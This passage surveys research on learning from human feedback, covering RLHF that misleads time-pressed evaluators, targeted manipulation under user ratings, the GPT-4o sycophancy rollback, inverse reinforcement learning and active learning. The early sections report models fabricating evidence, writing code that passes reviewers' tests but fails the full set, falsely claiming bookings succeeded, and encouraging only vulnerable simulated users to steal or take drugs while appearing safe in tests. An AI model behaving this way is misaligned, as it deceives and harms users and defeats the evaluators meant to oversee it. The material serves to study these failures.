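In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The reading models were trained with one of two reward models, and the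 programming model earned its reward when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Training hardly changed how often the models were right.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
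| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained reading models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full test set.

These numbers do not show that ordinary RLHF teaches deception, though they are widely cited as proof of it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. The models being trained received a passage cut so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases it did not contain enough to answer the question,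 but they could still learn to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with a newer language model and without cutting any text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The comparison isn't clean, because when they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

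The original team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that people short of time can't check a long passage either. The second point is fair, but the human evaluators had the passage and the reward models did not. The experiment shows that training against an uninformed judge can produce answers that fool informed people in a hurry. How often this happens when the judge can see the evidence is a separate question, and the 72% is a reason for some optimism.

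### Singling out the people who can be won over

Chandna and colleagues accept that a stronger case exists where a product learns from its own users. Carroll had helped to lead a study of this, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons. Other language models played the users, in conversations that covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and politics.

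When every simulated user could be won over by bad behaviour, the model learned to behave badly within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to steal or take drugs.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This makes its behaviour very hard to predict from testing. A tester who held 50 conversations with randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of meeting no vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

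Attempts to correct the behaviour did not work well. Even when standard safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell, though the model's scores on the safety tests improved. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

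The researchers simulated all of these users and built the weakness into them. The study therefore does not estimate how many real people would reward such behaviour, but it does show that the number need not be large. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to the GPT-4o model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update, which had learned partly from real users, had reached all users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

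OpenAI's training combined many reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the causes.

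Before the launch, the results of automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests the company used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because the trial users liked the model. Their approval was not an independent check, because the model had been trained partly on approval.

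By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could stop the system within days because it had kept an old copy and ran the service centrally. But it did not correct what the model had learned, and it had failed to foresee how the model would behave. OpenAI has since committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking a launch on expert judgement even when the metrics are good.

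### How far the remedies work

The 2017 Pong result suggested that people should keep comparing an agent's behaviours as it changes. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β · d · log k to the final gold score. By this formula, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

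Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people and a small language model as the policy. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement had mostly tapered off after three, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. The starting point for each round matters more for control. Restarting from the original model was reliable, but a policy that continued from the latest version or from a blend often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. New feedback doesn't necessarily remove a bad behaviour that the policy has already learned, and returning to a version that never had it is more reliable.

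Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. A behaviour that exploits a quirk of one model then gains little reward. Wolf and colleagues report that averaging had brought limited improvements in earlier work and that cautious scoring looked more promising. Neither is likely to help against flattery, because if the raters preferred agreement, every model trained on their choices will tend to reward it.

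**Limits on change.** Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit is still useful if developers know where to set it, which depends in part on the number of comparisons.

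*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the real gain from M comparisons and a KL limit of K. Ignoring constants, the ceiling is the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Developers should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M, since a looser limit adds risk without raising the ceiling. By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about 35%. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise to other answers, for better or worse, so the experimental fit is more persuasive than the proof.

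A general limit restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Shapira and colleagues instead propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing and changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. This lets people control one fault precisely, if they know about it beforehand and can recognise it in an answer.

**Better-informed judges.** OpenAI dealt with the deceptive robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. A hand that only appeared to grasp then no longer won comparisons, but somebody had to notice the problem first. The jump from 49% to 72% in the reading task also came partly from giving the judge, a reward model, the text it was judging. Nobody has yet repeated the human half of the experiment, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would fool people any less often when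 they have three minutes and a 5,000-token passage.

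## Can a machine infer what people want by watching them?

Praise, criticism and comparisons take up people's time. Hospital staff also carry medicines themselves, and at the junction they weigh extra minutes against disturbing sleeping patients. If a program could work out from their routes what they care about, nobody would have to press buttons or judge clips. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it involves finding a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning involves finding the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward.

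Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A program that only copied the staff's turns would be no use in another building, but one that learned how much they value saving a minute or keeping a ward quiet could use that knowledge on any floor plan. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

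### One behaviour, many rewards

If each minute carries a penalty of *a* and passing the ward carries a penalty of *b*, the long route scores −3*a* and the short one −*a* − *b*. If the staff always take the long route, and always choose the best route, then −3*a* must be at least −*a* − *b*, so *b* is at least 2*a*. We can infer nothing more from their behaviour. The penalty for a minute could be 1 and the penalty for the ward 3, or the ward's could be 300. Both penalties could also be zero, because every route would then be equally good.

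Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Among the rewards that fit, they suggested choosing one that makes the observed behaviour outscore the alternatives by a wide margin, while keeping the rewards small. This gives a single answer, though not necessarily the true one. If a and b must each lie between 0 and 5, the margin b − 2a is widest when a is 0 and b is 5, so a program that only maximised the margin would infer that the staff don't mind delay at all.

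### Doing as well as a person without knowing why

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the ambiguity. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, here minutes and ward crossings. Their program works out how much of each feature the staff accumulate on an average trip, and searches for a policy with the same averages:

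1. Start with any policy and record its averages.
2. Find the weights under which the staff beat every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The program then mixes the policies it has collected. If the staff go around the ward on 9 trips in 10, they average 2.8 minutes and 0.1 crossings per trip, ignoring discounting. A robot that goes around with probability 0.9 has the same averages, so its expected total, −2.8*a* − 0.1*b*, equals the staff's for any *a* and *b*. More generally, if each of the robot's averages is within ε of the staff's, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the totals differ by at most ε. The robot therefore does about as well as the staff by their own standard,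 even if nobody learns what that standard is.

Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With *k* features, a discount factor γ and a permitted failure rate δ, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,750 trips. Much less can be enough in practice. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, ranging from "nice" to "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The program reproduced every style. This is good evidence that a short demonstration can direct a system towards either safe or dangerous behaviour, although the researchers chose the final policies by inspecting them. The learned weights were a less reliable account of what the driver wanted. For a style that was supposed to ignore other cars, they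 included a small reward for collisions.

The guarantee also depends on the list of features. Suppose the staff cross the ward only to carry emergency blood, on one trip in ten. If urgency isn't on the list, a robot can match their averages by crossing on a random tenth of its trips. It would then wake patients for routine deliveries and often take the long way with emergency blood. Abbeel and Ng show that the possible loss grows with the largest part of the reward that the features leave out.

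### Better routes are more likely

Many mixtures of policies can match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that spreads probability most evenly across routes. Where actions have predictable results, this makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with whole routes as the options and β set to 1. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the pharmacy, and two of them begin with the same turn. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas a model that applies the formula turn by turn gives 50% to the route with a different first turn and 25% to each of the other two.

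If the staff take the long route 9 times in 10, the odds are 9 to 1, and the difference between the two rewards must be the natural logarithm of 9:

b − 2a = 2.2.

To find costs that satisfy this, the program compares its predictions with the staff's averages. With both costs at zero, it predicts that the staff take each route half the time, averaging 2 minutes and 0.5 crossings per trip. The staff actually average 2.8 minutes and 0.1 crossings, so the program lowers the cost of a minute, raises the cost of crossing the ward, and repeats until the averages match. If costs can be negative, it ends with a minute cost of −0.88 and a ward cost of 0.44, as though the staff enjoyed every extra minute in the corridor. If they can't, it ends with a minute cost of 0 and a ward cost of 2.2. Starting from other values, it could end with a minute cost of 1 and a ward cost of 4.2.

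All three answers describe this junction perfectly. They give different predictions if building work lengthens the detour to ten minutes, because the difference between the rewards is then b − 9a.

| Cost of a minute | Cost of passing the ward | Long route chosen when it takes 3 minutes | Long route chosen when it takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 0.44 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 90% |
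| 1 | 4.2 | 90% | under 1% |

Watching more trips at the old junction would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise. A nurse who has seen the robot behave well there for a year still cannot know what it will do after the building work, and neither can an engineer who has compared its predictions with the staff's records.

An engineer can adjust an inferred reward. With a = 1, raising the penalty for crossing the ward from 4.2 to 10 makes the robot go around it on more than 99.9% of trips when the detour takes three minutes, and the new penalty also applies to any other ward. The nurses have less influence because they can only correct the robot by walking differently. If the program has recorded 1,000 trips and the staff then go around the ward 100 times in a row, the share of long routes rises from 90% to 91%.

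### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

A road network is a better test than one junction because drivers face many different trade-offs between time and other concerns. Ziebart and colleagues used 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

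The model's most likely route between the start and destination matched, on average, 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected time. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. So the drivers' choices contained information about more than time, though the model still missed a large part of many routes.

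*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later applied inverse reinforcement learning to the worldwide road network, which had about 200 million states. The program trained on 110 million routes that people had driven while using navigation. The learned reward produced exactly the route that the driver took on 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for Google's comparison method, which used travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. The relative gain was about 16% for cars and about 24% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, though the researchers measured the two-wheeler gain only in selected cities.

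The best model gave every road segment its own adjustable reward, in addition to a neural network that used features such as speed limits. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This improved the recommended route, but the reward compensated for an error in the map rather than reflecting a special preference for that road. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even after they have filtered out poor-quality trips.

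Because the rewards for individual roads are stored in a database, an engineer can look up a strange one and find out what caused it. This makes the system easier to control than one whose policy is encoded in a neural network. A driver who dislikes a recommended route cannot do this, and is one of millions whose trips shape the reward. The researchers also trained separate models for different regions, and each did worse outside its own. They attribute this to local preferences. Some of it may also come from rewards that had adjusted to local map errors, as in Nottingham, since those adjustments would be of no use elsewhere.

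### Watching people in more than one place

Watching the same staff in a second building reduces the ambiguity at the hospital junction. Suppose the detour there takes five minutes and they choose it half the time. The two routes must then have equal rewards, so b = 4a. Combined with b − 2a = 2.2, this gives a penalty of 1.1 for each minute and 4.4 for going through the ward. The program can now predict that the staff would take a ten-minute detour on only about 0.4% of trips.

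*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a more general result from 2022. If the effects of actions differ enough between the observed environments, a learned reward will transfer to new ones, even if the data do not determine that reward completely. Observing ten hospitals with the same three-minute detour would therefore add nothing, because actions would have the same effects in each.

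*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such guarantees to people who are slightly wrong about the goal. If their behaviour fits a reward close to the true one in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as their own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The result does not cover people who never vary their choices. If the staff went around the ward on every trip, the program could infer that they preferred to, but not how many more minutes they would accept. It can infer how strong the preference is because they occasionally go through the ward.

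### Preferences or mistakes?

All these calculations assume that people tend to choose what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a program that must also learn how people's choices relate to what they want. It splits a person's behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which is everything that turns the reward into action, including biases, forgetfulness and mistakes. The program can observe only the behaviour that the two produce together.

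Any reward can then explain any behaviour. The staff may want quiet wards and plan well, or they may want to wake the patients and reliably choose the wrong route. Both explanations predict the same turn at every junction in every building, so more observation cannot rule out the second, however absurd it sounds. A robot that adopted the second reward and planned competently would drive through as many wards as it could to wake the patients.

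When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that the principle does not help here. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the explanation that the staff are trying to wake patients and failing is about as simple as the explanation that they are being considerate. Some useless explanations are probably simpler than either. One is that the staff want nothing and just follow fixed habits. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do, and so never make mistakes.

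The proofs depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones rests on a less formal argument. A full account of a person's biases would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind when somebody presents the question differently.

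Inverse reinforcement learning can still work despite this result, and the taxi data show that it can predict people well. But a program needs some assumptions about what counts as a sensible choice, and it cannot learn these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions". Ziebart and colleagues' formula assumes that people are more likely to take better routes, which immediately rules out the patient-wakers, and few people would object to that. A tired nurse who takes the short route at the end of every night shift is a harder case. Under the formula, those trips are evidence that quiet matters less, while the nurse might call them lapses. Whoever writes the program chooses between these interpretations, perhaps without realising it.

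### A slightly wrong model of the person

Some assumption is unavoidable, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct one doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the program assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated. The same is true if the program is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

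Such a small error can do so much damage because some very large rewards cancel out and so don't change behaviour. Imagine a bonus of 900 for entering the corridor beside the ward and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a minute later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the later penalty is equivalent to 900 now and cancels the bonus exactly. A program that assumes 0.9 therefore cannot tell whether the bonus and the penalty belong in the reward. But if the factor is really 0.91, the penalty is equivalent to 910, which leaves a net loss of 10, far more than the 2.2 that separates the staff's two routes.

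An error in the assumed noise level is harmless by comparison. If the staff are twice as consistent as the program assumes, it infers costs that are twice as large but still ranks the routes in the same order.

These results concern the worst case when any reward is possible. A reward with only two costs has no room for hidden bonuses. If a minute costs 1, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 moves the estimated cost of the ward only from 3.91 to 3.94. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of the trouble, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. A short list of features makes the inference stable, but it may leave out the emergency blood. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of people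 caused large errors, but better models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, but it is harder to know when the model is good enough. Skalse and Abate prove exactly how far behaviour may depart from a model before the error in the inferred reward passes a chosen limit, but they admit that these conditions are difficult to interpret.

### Modelling the mistakes

Some researchers build known human weaknesses into the model. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. A nurse may plan to walk around a ward to keep it quiet, then take the shortcut through it on reaching the door. Under constant discounting, this choice suggests that the nurse cares little about quiet. A model that allows for impatience can treat the original plan as better evidence of what the nurse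 wants.

Google's researchers modelled the limits of planning. Their best method assumes that drivers weigh all possible routes over the next ten steps and take the best-looking route after that. It trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate. But the gain over the next-best inverse method for cars was only 0.4%, so this is weak evidence about how drivers think.

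Other apparent mistakes come from gaps in the records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a clinician's good decision can look bad when the clinician saw something that nobody wrote down. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions optimal. If a sometimes-blocked corridor would explain the staff's odd detours, an analyst can ask about the corridor before concluding that the staff prefer longer routes.

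People's behaviour also changes as they gain experience. A new nurse may cross the ward for a month because nobody has mentioned the other corridor. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human error assumed a person's behaviour stays fixed, and develops ways to infer preferences while the person is still learning. In the hospital, the machine could give less weight to trips from the nurse's first month.

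*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) attributes people's errors to inattention. A nurse showing the robot how to carry a tray may concentrate on keeping it level and forget about noise. The robot then asks for extra demonstrations aimed at the neglected feature. The program assumes that the nurse wanted the same thing throughout but paid more attention to noise the second time, so it gives each feature its own β in each set of demonstrations. The researchers chose the values of β using simulated feedback, and a real nurse's attention may not follow the same pattern.

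Skalse and Abate also recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. A comparison, in which a person chooses between two routes, can cover a situation that the staff have never faced, such as a ten-minute detour. The answer still depends on human judgement, and a program that made no assumptions could explain it as a mistake as easily as it could a demonstrated route. But different kinds of input tend to go wrong in different ways. Habit may lead a tired nurse through the ward every night without affecting the same nurse's choice between two routes on a screen. At the hospital junction, a few answers about the ten-minute detour would distinguish a robot that takes it 90% of the time from one that almost never does, provided that the program asks the nurse about it.

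## Which questions should a learner ask?

The question about the ten-minute detour is useful because the two explanations of the staff's behaviour predict different answers to it. Most questions a program could ask a nurse are much less useful. In active learning, the program looks for the useful ones itself. It usually starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, such as a year of recorded trips. It trains a model on the labelled cases, scores every case in the pool by how much its label should help, and asks the person to label the most promising one. It then adds the answer to the training data and repeats the process.

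### Ten labels instead of a thousand

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 trips, ordered by how many minutes the robot would lose by avoiding the ward. The nurse accepts every detour up to a certain length and rejects all longer ones, but the program doesn't know where the cut-off is. It asks about trip 500. If the nurse accepts that detour, the cut-off must be further along, so the program asks about trip 750. Each answer halves the number of possible positions. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten answers are enough to find the cut-off, and the program can fill in the other 990 labels itself. If it chose trips at random, it would need about 670 labels on average to find the two trips on either side of the cut-off.

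Real problems rarely have a single sharp cut-off. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives an artificial example with two clusters of points. A model trained on 30 chosen labels was right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for one trained on 30 random labels. The gap after 30 labels was smaller, at 81% against 73%, when the task was to tell real online posts about baseball from posts about hockey.

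### Three ways to score a question

The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, asks about the case where the model is least sure of the answer. If ŷ is the answer that the model thinks most likely for case *x*, the score is

U(x) = 1 − P(ŷ|x).

A trip on which the model gives "go around" a probability of 55% scores 0.45, and one on which it gives 95% scores 0.05. Many programs use the entropy instead, which takes every possible answer *y* into account:

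H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) · log₂ P(y|x).

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the odds are even, 0.47 bits when they are 90 to 10, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Query by committee trains several models that all fit the answers so far, and asks about the case on which they disagree most. If V(y) of the C models vote for answer *y*, a common score is the entropy of the vote:

−Σ (V(y)/C) · log₂ (V(y)/C).

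With eight models, a 4–4 split scores 1, a 6–2 split scores 0.81 and a unanimous vote scores 0.

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about which hypothesis *h* is true:

gain(x) = H(answer) − Σ P(h) · H(answer | h).

The sum is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the program knew the right hypothesis. Subtracting it matters because people are not perfectly consistent, so the program may learn nothing from an answer it could not predict.

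At the hospital junction, suppose the program assigns equal probability to two explanations. In the first, time carries no penalty and crossing the ward carries a penalty of 2.2. In the second, each minute carries a penalty of 1 and crossing the ward adds 4.2, so the one-minute short route totals 5.2 and the three-minute detour totals 3. The detour is better by 2.2 under both explanations, so both predict a 90% chance that the nurse would choose it. The entropy of the answer is 0.47 bits, and it would still be 0.47 bits if the program knew which explanation was right, so the information gain is zero.

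For the ten-minute detour, the two explanations give a 90% and a 0.8% chance that the nurse would go around, which average about 45%. The entropy of the answer is 0.994 bits, and the average entropy within the two explanations is 0.269 bits. The question therefore gains about 0.73 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle which explanation is right. If the answer is that the nurse would go around, the first explanation becomes 99% likely. If the answer is that the nurse would go through, the second becomes 91% likely.

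Suppose the program could also ask which of two identical lifts the nurse would take. Both explanations predict an even split, so the answer has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Uncertainty sampling would choose this question over the ten-minute detour, although the answer gives no information about wards or minutes. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) uses the information-gain rule to find the best of several language models with few labels. If two leading candidates give similar responses to a question, it is unlikely to show which is better, however difficult it is.

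### Where the savings disappear

The search for the cut-off relies on every answer being right. If the nurse gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance of at least one mistake in ten questions, and a mistake on the first sends all the later questions to the wrong half of the list. Calculations of information gain can allow for errors, but each question then yields less information. If the nurse taps the wrong button one time in five, the question about the ten-minute detour yields only 0.22 bits. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, describe an earlier study of noisy labels that could not identify a selection strategy more robust than the others.

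The cases a program chooses to ask about are also a skewed sample. If it asks mainly about borderline detours, the nurse may reject half of them, even if the nurse would reject only 2% of the detours on ordinary trips. Technical details of the selection method can also skew the sample. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses comparisons for training language models by how strongly each would affect the model. Longer texts tend to produce smaller effects by this measure, so the method rescales the scores to avoid favouring short answers. To measure accuracy fairly, a team needs a separate set of labelled cases that the program did not choose. According to the review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), studies almost never count these labels in the budget they report.

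At the start, the model may have too little data to predict which questions would help. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), a neural network learned to estimate properties of blood flow. Choosing cases at random gave the largest improvement with 4, 8, 16 and 32 training cases, and the active strategies did better only with 64 and 128.

Confident errors are the failures that matter most for control. Suppose the robot has learned that the corridor past the chapel is always a good route, but its training hasn't covered funerals. Uncertainty sampling gives the corridor a low score because the robot is confident about it. A committee also gives it a low score if all its members learned from the same trips and made the same mistake. Information gain compares only the hypotheses on the program's list, so if none of them involves funerals, a question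 about funerals appears to have no value.

Asking about some cases at random is a simple safeguard. If the robot is confidently wrong on 5% of trips, questions about 59 random trips have a 95% chance of including at least one where it is confidently wrong. The ideal search takes only ten questions, and the nurse will find most of the 59 pointless.

### Is it better than choosing at random?

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared active and random selection of the images to be labelled when training neural networks to classify images. The experiments used three sets of images, added 500 labels per round and were each repeated 20 times. Active learning alone improved average accuracy over the rounds by only 1% to 4% relative to random selection. Training on altered copies of the labelled images, or starting from a network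 that had already learned from other images, improved it by up to 60%. With the best combination of these techniques, some uncertainty-based strategies still beat random selection, but by a small margin. These strategies also required retraining the network after every round, 20 to 60 times in all.

Some tasks benefit far more. In *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026), a network predicted how materials with a repeating structure would affect light. With uncertainty sampling, it needed 935 labeled examples on average to match its accuracy with 2,500 chosen at random.

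Larger comparisons don't give a typical figure for how many labels active learning saves. Gonsior and colleagues describe one in which random choice beat most active strategies in 89% of experiments, and another in which more than half the strategies tested showed no significant advantage over random choice. They ran over 4.6 million combinations of settings to find out why such studies disagree, and suggest that two studies with different settings would reach the same conclusion only by chance. The biodiversity review cites differences of up to 13% in the reported performance of random choice itself, between studies that used the same data and settings. A hospital would therefore have to test active learning on its own trips, and the test would use some of the labels the hospital hoped to save.

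### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so they have a strong reason to choose questions well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind had a model write 16 answers to each request. A reward model with 100 small networks made 100 predictions of which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the program asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a request to classify a comment as positive or negative, the program chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", a comparison expected to teach it little.

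With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched an ordinary one trained on 200,000. Choosing better questions accounted for only part of this tenfold gain. The new system also updated its model after every 64 comparisons and asked about fresh answers, while the ordinary system compared only answers written by the starting model. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both changes. They also project a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons, but this projection extends the ordinary system's curve to a billion comparisons, about 5,000 times as many as they used.

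In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 language models and got comparable or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels. Their best methods selected pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. This worked better than selecting the pair with the most uncertain outcome, which suggests that the comparison that reveals most about people's preferences is not always the best one to train on.

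*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active choice. The study trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method picked the requests for which the model's answers were least predictable, and then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. It took about 20 times as long per update as random choice and did not consistently produce answers that the judges preferred. It helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In safety training with two of the judges, random choice lowered this model's scores on general tests by an average of 10 to 12 points, because some runs went badly wrong, while active choice barely lowered them.

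These results are compatible. Oh and colleagues' random baseline also used fresh answers from the current model, so it already had one of the advantages behind DeepMind's tenfold gain. They tested only one selection method, and a better one might have helped. The savings in people's time remain uncertain because AI models did the judging in all three studies. An AI judge doesn't get tired of close comparisons, and in DeepMind's experiment the same simulated judge supplied the training choices and scored the results.

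### A robot that keeps asking

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz studied how constant questions affect the person answering them. Twenty-four people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures made from two paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. There were 552 possible arrangements. Simon kept track of all the rules that best fitted the examples so far, and could ask the teacher to swap one shape for another to make an arrangement that some of those rules would accept and others would reject.

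Each of the 24 people taught the robot Simon under four conditions: Simon asked no questions, asked after every example, asked only when the teacher's examples had become uninformative, or asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?" Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples when it could ask questions. When it couldn't, only six people taught the concept exactly. The three ways of asking did not differ significantly in how well Simon learned.

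Simon's questions also helped teachers judge its progress more accurately. Without questions, teachers overestimated what it had learned, which could lead them to stop too early. When Simon asked questions, they underestimated what it had learned, though by a smaller margin, so they kept teaching after it had finished learning and saved no significant amount of time.

People felt least in control when Simon asked a question after every example. They rated this method 4.46 on average, on a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did). Some enjoyed how easy it was, one of them "because I didn't have to think", but others felt bombarded. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) report that some participants said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. They add that another team found similar reactions to a film recommender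 that asked questions.

When they had to choose between the two more restrained methods, two-thirds of participants preferred to decide when Simon could ask questions. The other third preferred to leave the timing to Simon because that took less effort and seemed more balanced. Participants answered a larger share of the questions when Simon asked constantly, although the researchers had expected them to answer more willingly when it asked less often. This may be partly because more of the questions were useless when Simon asked only occasionally. Simon could change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask an uninformative question to reach a useful one, and participants often noticed.

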